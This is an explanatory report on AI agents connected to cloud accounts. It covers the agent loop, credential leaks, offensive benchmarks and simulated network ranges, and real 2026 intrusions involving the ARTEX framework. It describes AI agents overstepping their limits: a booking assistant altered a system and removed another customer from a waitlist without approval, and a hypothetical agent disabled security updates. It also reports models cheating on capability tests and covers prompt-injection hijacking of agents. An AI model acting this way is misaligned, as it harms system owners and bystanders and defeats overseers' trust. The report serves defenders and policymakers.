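# Hacking risks from AI systems connected to cloud infrastructure, and how that capability could be regulated

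## What it means to connect an AI system to the cloud

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands or calling other services, over many steps. Cloud infrastructure consists of computers, storage and services that customers rent over a network and control with software commands. Companies are quickly adopting agents that run on rented machines, hold keys to company data and do maintenance that human administrators used to do by hand. This arrangement creates a hacking risk because anyone with the right key can operate a cloud account by sending it commands, and current models write such commands well and can also find and exploit weaknesses in software with little human help. People disagree about how strictly governments should control that ability, and the disagreement depends on basic facts about what an agent is, whose keys it holds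 and what those keys give access to.

### The agent loop

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. Anthropic explains in the documentation for its agent software that its Claude models need tools to do anything else. A program around the model runs these tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this program works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

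In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in one file. Claude runs the tests, gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests and reports that they pass. The user supplied a goal and a file name, and Claude chose each step based on the results of earlier ones. An intrusion can work in much the same way. When a command fails, the attacker uses the error message to adjust the next one.

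Blocking one of an agent's actions doesn't necessarily end its task. When the surrounding program blocks a tool call, the model receives the refusal as the result of that call, and according to Anthropic it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. Limits can also cover less than a user would assume. Codex has a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it, but Bolin notes that this sandbox applies only to the command tool that comes with Codex. Tools that the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. In a long session, the software also replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may be lost. An order such as "leave the backups alone" could disappear this way, but the summary wouldn't give the agent permission to delete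 the backups if it never had it.

### Commands and credentials

The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* describes the cloud as a model in which customers specify workloads and providers carry them out. A customer can copy a database, start a hundred machines or delete them all by sending messages to the provider, without the physical access that changing a machine in a traditional server room may require. Each message comes with a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is asking and what they may do. The provider's identity and access management service checks the credential, and if it is valid and its permissions cover the request, the provider carries out the request.

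Many of these credentials belong to programs. A billing program that reads a database every night, for example, needs its own account, known as a service identity (usually called a "service principal" in Azure, Microsoft's cloud). Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that these credentials can leak along with the code when developers leave them in configuration files or scripts. Anyone who finds one can act under a legitimate identity and blend in with normal operations. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* adds that multifactor authentication, passkeys and fingerprint checks for employees will not stop an attacker who uses valid application credentials.

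This weakness predates AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Azure AD Credentials Exposed in Public App Settings File* describes how the security firm Resecurity found an application's ID and secret in a settings file that anyone on the internet could open. An attacker could have used them to sign in as the trusted application and, depending on its permissions, read the company's files and email. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, explains that static keys like these do not prove identity, so any person or service that obtains one can use it.

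### Where the AI runs, what it may use, what it attacks

People use "connected to the cloud" for three different situations, and a lot of imprecise discussion of the risk comes from confusing them.

An AI system can run in the cloud. Most large models do their computing in data centres, and the leading AI companies have partnered with cloud providers to get the hardware. Parts of the same agent can also run in different places. For example, the Codex program can run on a user's laptop while the model it queries runs on a remote server. Running on a rented machine does not by itself give an agent any control over the cloud account used to rent it.

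The cloud can also be a set of tools for an agent. Someone gives the agent a credential that lets it read, change or delete things in a cloud account. An agent on an office desktop can hold such a credential as easily as one in a data centre.

The cloud can also be the target, when an agent tries to enter an account without permission. To get in, the agent needs a stolen credential or a software flaw.

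One agent can fit all three descriptions, for example if it runs on a company's rented machine, has tools for that company's storage, and then breaks into a part of the account it wasn't authorized to access. The distinction still matters for regulation because different parties can stop the agent. The provider that hosts the agent can shut down its machine, and the company that issued a credential can revoke it. The owner of a target often can't do either and has to rely on its own defenses.

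### An agent that tidies files

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its stored files by removing duplicates, moving old reports to cheaper storage, and deleting temporary copies. The task is harmless, but the identity the agent uses determines what else it could do.

The fastest way to start is for an employee to lend the agent their own login, which NIST describes as already common. The agent can then reach whatever the employee can, perhaps including mail and contracts, and its actions will be logged as the employee's. Another quick option is a long-lived key to the storage service. Such keys tend to open the whole service, so the agent could delete customer records as easily as temporary files. The careful option is a separate service identity that can only list, move and delete files in the relevant folders. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a person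 or program only the access its task requires.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. A conventional clean-up script does the same few things every night, so an administrator can list the permissions it needs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), leaves open how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions can't be fully predicted at deployment. The file-tidying agent may turn out to need access to a database to check whether a report is still in use. Someone grants the access, and it stays in place after the check. Microsoft's annual threat report for 2026, quoted in Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, lists agents accumulating access "that's rarely revoked" among its main concerns.

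NIST observes that developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, which are the kinds of files a tidying agent opens. The agent can therefore reach anything its own permissions allow, plus anything allowed by a working key it finds. NIST also warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may gain more access by exploiting vulnerabilities or using orphaned credentials, which are keys that still work but that nobody looks after. The warning is general and includes no measured rate, but it suggests that a review of the agent's own permissions would understate what it can reach.

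### What makes a system secure

A secure system here means one with deliberate barriers around it, and security is a matter of degree. The stages of an attack help explain what each barrier is for. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, published by the Atlantic Council in February 2024, condenses a standard catalogue of attack techniques into five stages: scouting the target, gaining access, acquiring more privileges and moving to other machines or accounts (lateral movement), doing the damage or taking the data, and hiding from the defenders throughout.

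Isolation is meant to stop an attacker from reaching a system at all. In its strictest form, the system has no link to the internet. Within a network, barriers between its parts limit an attacker's lateral movement. A sandbox instead confines a program and limits what it can reach outside.

Access control is supposed to keep out people and programs that lack permission, and to limit what those with permission can do. It has to keep working even after a break-in.

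Patching closes known flaws in software. The Atlantic Council counts 339,010 entries in the main US vulnerability database as of March 2026, but only 1,551 in the government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Many organisations don't keep up even with the shorter list. *AI agents must be given limited access to network* (Aryan, 2026) reports a Microsoft executive's complaint that attackers in 2026 were still exploiting vulnerabilities from 2020. Patching does nothing against a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, until someone discovers it and writes a fix.

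Monitoring is meant to catch whatever gets past other defences, early enough for someone to respond. It works by spotting unusual behaviour, so it has trouble detecting an intruder who uses a trusted identity in roughly the usual way.

These barriers are weaker against an attacker who has a valid stolen credential. The attacker doesn't need a software flaw, so patching doesn't help. Customers normally manage their cloud accounts over the internet, so isolation often doesn't apply. The remaining defenses are limits on the credential's permissions, monitoring that can tell the thief from the owner, and protections on the data itself, such as the deletion locks that limited the damage in one 2026 intrusion that Biometric Update covers.

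### Three ways an attack can begin

In the most familiar kind of AI attack, a person chooses the target or objective and an AI agent does some or all of the technical work. Microsoft's 2026 report, as quoted by Mondaq, says that "most observed campaigns still retain human direction". It adds that the most advanced systems have shown they can manage whole attacks in laboratories and in early real cases.

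An AI can also attack without instruction or malice if it has an ordinary goal and a poorly enforced boundary. On 1 May CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on agents produced jointly with its Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that switches off security updates because they cause restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting a goal as written while defeating its purpose. In a low-stakes real case in August, an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes in Australia altered the booking system, without the user's approval, to reserve them further ahead than the rules allowed. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected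 actions* (2026) adds that it also took another customer off a waiting list, again without approval, and could not undo the change.

Finally, an outsider may hijack someone else's AI. The usual method is prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI agent will read it in order to make the agent act against its user's wishes. A phishing email, for instance, can carry instructions aimed at the agent that sorts the mailbox. This works because the agent's loop puts text from a web page or an email into the same prompt as the user's request. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reported that an Anthropic coding agent could expose a software project's secrets when it processed untrusted content. An attacker may also work through a tool the agent relies on. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to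 finance systems, email and contracts. The attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the agent acted under a trusted identity.

It is hard to say how common hijacking is. In 90 days of data from AI workloads on Azure, malicious links inserted through model and tool outputs made up 52% of the attack activity observed, according to Microsoft's report (via Mondaq). This figure is a share of the attacks on one provider's platform and doesn't show how many succeeded.

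The rules that could help depend on how the hacking starts. Checking who may use a powerful model can help against a person who directs an attack, but it does little about a legitimate customer whose agent oversteps or follows malicious instructions in an email. Real cases can also fit more than one category, as when a person orders a limited break-in and the agent goes well past the limit.

### The early warnings

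Proposals to regulate these risks predate capable AI agents. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published *Cybersecurity and AI*, which said the institute expected "autonomously-initiated hacking" in the near term. *Cybersecurity and AI* asked the US government to require registration of large training runs, identity checks on customers, and a pre-release licence conditional on independent audits. It also proposed strict liability, which would make developers liable for harm their systems caused or facilitated even without proof of negligence. The brief offered little evidence for its hacking forecast, which rested mainly on the observation that AI systems were gaining the ability to set their own subtasks.

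DFRLab's assessment four months later was less alarmed and more empirical. In a June 2023 experiment, four people, three of them with no coding experience, attempted hacking exercises with the help of either ChatGPT or a search engine. The chatbot helped novices produce working commands faster, but they were poorly equipped to notice when its answers were wrong. Because four people are too few to support firm conclusions, the report relied more on its review of published research. It found no evidence yet that language models could complete multiple phases of an attack without human intervention, but recommended that governments begin preparing for agents anyway. That finding is now out of date. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes an AI agent that found a leaked credential in public code, signed in with it and began taking data from a cloud vault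 five minutes after its search started. Microsoft disclosed the case in November 2026.

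## How well AI systems can hack in tests

The intrusion that Microsoft disclosed involved one agent and one target, which had leaked its own key. In tests, researchers can try many models against the same target and count how often each one gets in. The two main kinds of test are exploit benchmarks and cyber ranges. An exploit benchmark is a set of separate tasks, each about one weakness in one program. A cyber range is a simulated network where the attacker has to move from machine to machine and can do no real harm. The two kinds measure different skills, and a model can be weak at one and passable at the other.

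### One weakness at a time

Many software flaws at first only let an attacker crash a program. Turning that crash into control of the machine takes further work, and the two best-known benchmarks each test a different one of these steps.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can crash a program by triggering a known flaw. It uses 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing service had found in 188 open-source projects and that developers had since fixed. The agent gets the source code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, typically about two dozen words long. It must produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the fixed one, and the scoring is automatic.

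In the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest among models with extended reasoning turned off, at 17.9%. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5's score rose from 7.7% with minimal reasoning to 22.0% with high reasoning. The agents mostly solved the simpler tasks, which needed short inputs. They did much worse without the description. Given only the code, GPT-4.1 triggered the target flaw in 3.5% of cases.

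Those models are now old, and the newer scores are hard to compare with the original ones. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) trains cyber models and compares them with others on CyberGym. The open models all ran in one common set-up, but the paper marks its figures for closed models as reported by their developers.

A low score doesn't prove that a model is harmless, though. Wang and colleagues also ran two models on the current versions of 431 projects without giving them a particular flaw to look for. GPT-5, which had scored 22.0%, found 22 previously unreported flaws. An attacker doesn't need to solve a random sample of problems, because the few that turn out to be solvable can be enough.

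CyberGym contains only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, so it leaves out faulty login logic and most web application flaws. Its tests also end once an agent causes a crash. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) extends the approach by scoring agents on both finding flaws and patching them.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It includes 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to build an attack that runs code with privileges it shouldn't have, and prove it by reading a secret value that it can't reach any other way. A second AI agent reviews the attempt and rejects it if the attacker got in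 through a different flaw.

With two hours per task and the standard defences off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%), GPT-5.4 on 54 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. An attempt counted as a success only if it used the flaw the model had been shown. Mythos Preview read the secret value in another 69 tasks, and GPT-5.5 in another 90, by using a different flaw that they hadn't been told about. Those attempts have to be excluded when comparing models, but they would still be break-ins for the machine's owner.

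Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful attacks with standard defences switched on. One of these defences shuffles where a program keeps its data in memory, so that an attacker can't predict the location. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of the 157 tasks it had completed without the defences, GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120 and GPT-5.4 on 3 of 54. The other four models failed on every task they repeated. The defences stopped most of the attacks, but a smaller share of those by stronger models.

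All of these runs took place under special access programmes that remove a developer's filters for approved security research. With OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it ran any commands. That experiment used the standard prompt, so it doesn't show how well the filters would work against someone who disguised the request.

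The ranking of the top two models is somewhat uncertain because Anthropic helped run the Mythos Preview tests, the model had extra instructions, and only a Claude-based judge reviewed its attempts. The judge got 56 of 58 cases right when checked against human experts, and both errors favoured the attacker. These issues could slightly change the gap between the two models, but are unlikely to change the finding that both can write working exploits.

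AI systems can also hack cheaply. GPT-5.5 took about 70 minutes and cost about $35 per task on average, or roughly $260 per working exploit, counting failed attempts.

### Attacking a whole network

An exploit usually gives the attacker access to one machine. To reach anything valuable, the attacker may have to explore the network, collect passwords, gain higher privileges and move to another machine, many times over. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to measure how well AI agents can do this. The network has about 20 machines in four separate sections, and the attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network. A run counts as solved only if the agent completes all 32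 steps, but AISI also records how far each run gets.

Mythos Preview was the first model to solve the test. It finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16 steps. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Mythos Preview improved without a new model release, so test results for one version of a model can go out of date while its name stays the same.

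By summer, solving the range was no longer rare. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) counted four publicly released closed models that had done it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. For that assessment, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was due for release as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Kimi K3 solved the range once in 10 attempts and completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. AISI separately estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

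The latest scores found for "The Last Ones" are the July results, which were last updated in August. AISI's later report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September, covers attacks that nobody had asked the model to make, which is a separate problem from how far a model gets when told to attack.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If a model solves 3 of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and for 6 of 10 the range is about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap too much for completions alone to show that one version is better than another. The step averages (16, 22, then 28.5) are better evidence that models improved, because they also include the failed runs.

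Kimi K3's results also show that a model can do poorly on one kind of test and still succeed on the other. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run its own code, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Yet it once broke through a simulated company's entire network, probably because a weakly protected network doesn't require first-rate exploits. If so, withholding public access to the models best at writing exploits would protect such networks less than one might hope.

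AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to finish it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. In May, the newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. This result comes from one simulation and doesn't establish that the model could take over a working plant.

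### How fast the scores are rising

AISI also tracks the trend using what it calls a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a chosen reliability, in this case 80%. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on over a third of them and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It estimates each model's horizon from its results on these tasks, then fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date.

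In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to every 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Starting from 16 minutes, the horizon would reach 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether these results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. This is hard to settle because only six of the test's tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. When a model solves nearly every task, the data can show that its horizon is long but not how long.

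AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Without this limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do with more tokens.

The older 4.7-month estimate looks fairly solid by comparison. Leaving out any single model still gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months using data from METR, a research non-profit that measures the same thing for software tasks in general. The similar results are some evidence that the trend isn't an accident of AISI's choice of exercises, but they don't show whether it will last.

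### Company-like networks with decoys and defenders

AISI's ranges have a fixed path to the goal and no defenders. A group at Fudan University tried to make something closer to a real intrusion in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which has two sets of tasks. One contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications and tests whether an agent can find a way in from outside. The other contains eight simulated company networks with 156 machines and tests what the agent does once inside.

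In the network tasks, the agent gets only the address of an entry point. It must break into that machine, then take over as many others as it can. Only 43 of the 156 machines are on an attack path, and the other 113 are decoys. Some of the networks run antivirus software, and some contain honeypots (fake services that exist only to reveal intruders). A few have a second AI agent that defends the network and reacts to signs of attack such as repeated failed logins. The agent earns credit for a machine by leaving a marker file on it, and for the harder tasks the file must be in a location where only an administrator can write.

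GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six systems tested, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks, averaged over three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 14.5% of the web tasks and 15.0% of the network tasks. Mythos Preview was not tested. GPT-5.5 did much better with hints. It solved 33.0% of the web tasks when told which pages were vulnerable and to what kind of attack, and 46.3% of the network tasks when given a map of the network and a list of specific weaknesses.

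The gain from hints is consistent with how the agents failed. On the web tasks, they often never reached the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. Inside the networks, agents spent much of their effort on machines with nothing to exploit, and they were poor at using the access they gained. In one task, the agents took over a company wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that would have opened the code repository. A specialised hacking agent also failed this task.

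The successes are more worrying than a score of 31.7% may suggest. In one network, GPT-5.5 broke into a reporting application at the edge, took full control of that machine and found an administrator's login in its database. It used the login to enter a second section of the network, where it found a reusable key and took full control of another machine. From there it reached a third section and compromised a server, but never obtained the last credential it needed. Two barriers failed because working credentials were stored on machines that GPT-5.5 already controlled.

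Antivirus software gave only limited protection. When it deleted an agent's malicious file, the agent could change the file and regain access. But the agents kept setting off honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs. The score counts compromised machines, so an alert doesn't lower it unless a defender's response hinders the agent. The overall figures combine guarded and unguarded networks, so they don't show how much the defenders reduced the agents' success.

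Liu and colleagues limited each network task to 500 steps and two hours. They excluded 12 Opus 4.7 runs from the success rates because the model refused to continue on safety grounds. AISI's range runs had much higher limits, up to 100 million tokens each. The 31.7% here and the 3 in 10 on "The Last Ones" are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of tasks in mostly unfamiliar environments and the second is a count of complete takeovers along an attack path that the designers had planned.

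### What carries over to a defended network

Several features of "The Last Ones" make it easier than a real target. AISI states that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tooling, and that models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alert. The joint assessment with CAISI adds that the range contains an intentional attack path. The American closed models in that comparison also ran with their system-level safeguards off, unlike the versions ordinary customers get. AISI limits its conclusion from the April results to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" where the attacker already has access.

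Alerts matter because a long attack gives the defenders many chances to stop it. If each of the 32 steps carried an independent 5% chance of being noticed and stopped, an agent that made no mistakes would finish only about 19% of the time. At 10% per step, it would finish about 3% of the time. These detection rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the true figure for these models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The honeypot results from Fudan, which used later models, support this finding.

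However, noisy activity only helps defenders if someone is monitoring the network, and on many networks no one is. AISI's result applies to weakly defended networks, which many real organisations have, including those that in 2026 still hadn't fixed flaws from 2020. For these organisations, the range results are fairly direct evidence of the risk they face. For a bank with a security team on duty around the clock, the results are evidence that an attacker could automate the work, but it is still unknown whether the attack would succeed.

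Other features of the tests, such as limits on computing and time, push the scores down. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit. Given six hours on ExploitGym, it kept finding new exploits well past the two-hour mark, while Opus 4.6 had almost stopped after 30 minutes. Real attackers can also try again after a failure at little cost. The National Cyber Security Centre put a full attempt at a simulated company network at about £65, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, though no public model could finish that attack at the time.

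Models can also cheat on these tests, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the answer through a shortcut in the test set-up and the evaluators don't notice, it gets credit for a skill it may not have. ExploitGym uses a reviewing agent partly to catch this, and the Fudan group checks each claimed success against evidence from the target machines.

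These biases may not cancel out. More computing and more attempts help an agent that is stuck on a technical problem, but they may do little for one that a defender has removed from the network, and could make it easier to detect. The evidence does not yet include repeated runs on the same network with and without a competent defender. AISI says it is developing ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which could provide this evidence.

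The tests have a more basic gap in how they cover attacks on cloud accounts. CyberGym and ExploitGym measure skill with software flaws, but a thief with a valid key doesn't need that skill. AgentCyberRange includes the reuse of stolen passwords between machines, but Liu and colleagues say they left some methods untested, including the abuse of cloud permissions, phishing and attacks through suppliers.

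## How attackers use AI agents to break into cloud accounts

Attackers already rely on abusing cloud permissions, which the benchmarks hardly cover. In several intrusions that came to light in autumn 2026, agents entered cloud accounts with working credentials, so they didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

### Five minutes from search to theft

On 5 November 2026, Microsoft disclosed that attackers were using AI agents to search GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, for the secrets that applications use to sign in. One of these agents carried out the five-minute theft from a cloud vault. The search, the sign-in and the theft each succeeded for a different reason.

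The search worked because anyone can read public code on GitHub, including its old versions. A key that a developer deletes can still be found in the project's history, and it keeps working until someone revokes it. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a test by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for detecting leaked secrets. Its researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository, some in configuration files and others in the history or on side branches. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. It began looking for them within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a general security assessment. One of the keys it recovered existed only in the history, because the researchers had added it in one change and deleted it in the next.

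The sign-in worked because anyone holding the secret could sign in as the application.

The theft worked because the application had permission to read the vault. The vault was in Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys so that developers don't have to put them in code. Each secret in it may open another system. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that in 52.2% of intrusions that began with a valid account, the attackers harvested more credentials once inside. The figure comes from Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026.

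The agent also sent the vault a batch of requests that failed because they named the wrong version of the command format. Cloud services update this format, and each request has to name a version that the service supports. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the same credentials and the correct version.

Microsoft observed the sequence and timing of the requests. The claim that the agent corrected itself without human help is an inference, although Help Net Security states it as fact. Infobae reports only that Microsoft presented the retries as signs of adaptive problem-solving. A person would have to work fast to diagnose the error and resend the requests in 28 seconds, but an ordinary script with a list of versions to try could have done it. Infobae also notes that the five-minute figure describes one case, not an average.

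Press accounts disagree about whether the agent ran on ARTEX, a free framework for automated attacks. Help Net Security places the case in a campaign built on ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. In its summary of *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), Microsoft names ARTEX as the tool that attackers used to search GitHub, but refers only to "agents operating on behalf of threat actors" for what happened after the sign-in. Microsoft published a long analysis, *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), on 25 November, and the summary of it in *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, by the Japanese outlet @IT, lists the five-minute case among its examples. ARTEX was therefore probably involved, at least in the search, but these sources do not show that Microsoft has identified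 it as the software behind every step.

The answer makes little difference to defenders, because ARTEX has many equivalents. GitGuardian counted about 45 such frameworks, including variants. Only four included a dedicated scanner for secrets, and the others relied on general abilities such as running commands and reading web pages.

### How ARTEX divides the work

ARTEX is a tool built for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A GitHub user called Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), attackers were using it within weeks.

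The operator enters the targets and a goal, and a model breaks the goal into objectives that the software can check. A planning agent reads a shared record of the machines, services and weaknesses found so far and assigns short tasks to working agents. They carry out the tasks with real attack tools and add what they find to the record. After each addition, the planning agent decides what to do next, until the agents reach the objective or a set limit. A reporting agent writes up each confirmed finding with the steps needed to reproduce it.

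A single agent can lose early details when its software summarises a long session. ARTEX reduces this problem by keeping its findings in a shared database, so each working agent needs only its own assignment, and several can work at once. A failed attempt is a minor setback because the planning agent can assign a variation of it.

The operator can also choose the model. @IT reports that ARTEX accepts leading commercial models, open-weight models and models altered to remove their refusals. If one provider's usage limit runs out, ARTEX can switch to another provider or key. In GitGuardian's test, the model refused to use the credentials it had found, but the refusal came from the model, not ARTEX, so an attacker can try a different model.

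Withdrawing ARTEX did little to stop its spread. On 7 October the security firm CrowdStrike reported that an attacker, probably financially motivated, had used it to breach a South Korean finance company. The developer denied involvement and closed the source code, but by then GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed ownership of ARTEX in November and began selling a commercial version. Microsoft doesn't link ThreatBook to the attacks.

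Estimates of how widely people use ARTEX are rough. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that the security company Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants. Another company, Censys, found 1,465 servers with an ARTEX control panel exposed to the internet on 4 November, which it estimated to be about 815 installations. Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á* reports that Censys cautioned that some of these may belong to legitimate researchers.

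### Who uses it, and how often it works

By November, Microsoft had seen six groups, some state-backed and some financially motivated, add ARTEX to their tools. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes the most prominent, Salt Typhoon, as the Chinese group that had earlier broken into at least eight US telecommunications companies.

The best-documented ARTEX campaign is by Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that the group used ARTEX to speed up a compromise of ConnectWise, a supplier of software for managing other companies' computers. The group attempted to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments. One run of password spraying (trying likely passwords against many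 accounts) produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, at up to 2,900 a minute. The group went from first targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. @IT describes a case with the same timing in which the attackers attached a new credential to an application and gave the application the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in a Microsoft cloud environment. A credential attached this way can keep working after the company resets the password that let the attackers in.

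In a mid-November alert about ARTEX, the FBI reported that some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Microsoft gives the same figure for Storm-0940, so the two warnings may rest on some of the same incidents and shouldn't count as independent measurements of ARTEX's speed.

The other Microsoft case comes from *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026), which reports that a criminal group called Storm-3358 had used ARTEX against financial firms since October. The group looked for systems exposed to the internet and exploited flaws such as upload forms that didn't require a login. Kiến Thức notes that Microsoft did not say how many of these attempts succeeded.

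Most of the reports don't give success rates. CrowdStrike comes closest, having found that a group with links to China, which it calls VAPOR PANDA, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. It confirmed that the group had broken into nine of them and continued working there. That is less than 5%, though CrowdStrike may not have seen every success. Even a rate that low can be worthwhile for an attacker who can try 200 organisations in 11 days. Google's threat researchers called the current use of such tools unsophisticated but effective, and described one case in which attackers went from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes.

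Some of the most serious attributions are also the least certain. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* reports that unidentified attackers "apparently" used ARTEX in data thefts from three US intelligence agencies. It also reports that an ARTEX attack led the European Commission to shut down two staff applications.

### The Storm-3168 deletions

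In September Microsoft described an attacker who used automation mainly to destroy things. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) linked the attack to a group that the security firm Sysdig had earlier named JADEPUFFER. The attackers took over two service identities in a company's Azure account. The intrusion lasted 18 hours, according to *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (The Hacker News, 2026).

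Most of that time went on reconnaissance. The first identity carried out more than 300 successful lookups over about 15.5 hours. Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure* reports that the second listed the virtual machines and resource groups of two subscriptions in five seconds. It then requested the keys to a storage account that didn't exist, and when the request failed, it began the mass deletions. Within 35 minutes it attempted more than 150 operations to destroy resources or collect credentials, including over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes.

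Most of the targeted storage accounts were lost, because the second identity held roles that allowed it to delete them.

Resource locks, which block deletion until someone removes the lock, stopped some of the deletions, as did deletion protection on the storage itself. These protections worked because they didn't depend on distinguishing the attacker from the account's owner. The attackers also tried to disable backup and recovery features, so a company can't rely on backups that the same identity can delete. Biometric Update adds that the attempts to delete Azure SQL databases failed because the requests named an unsupported version, though the agent in the five-minute case recovered from the same kind of error.

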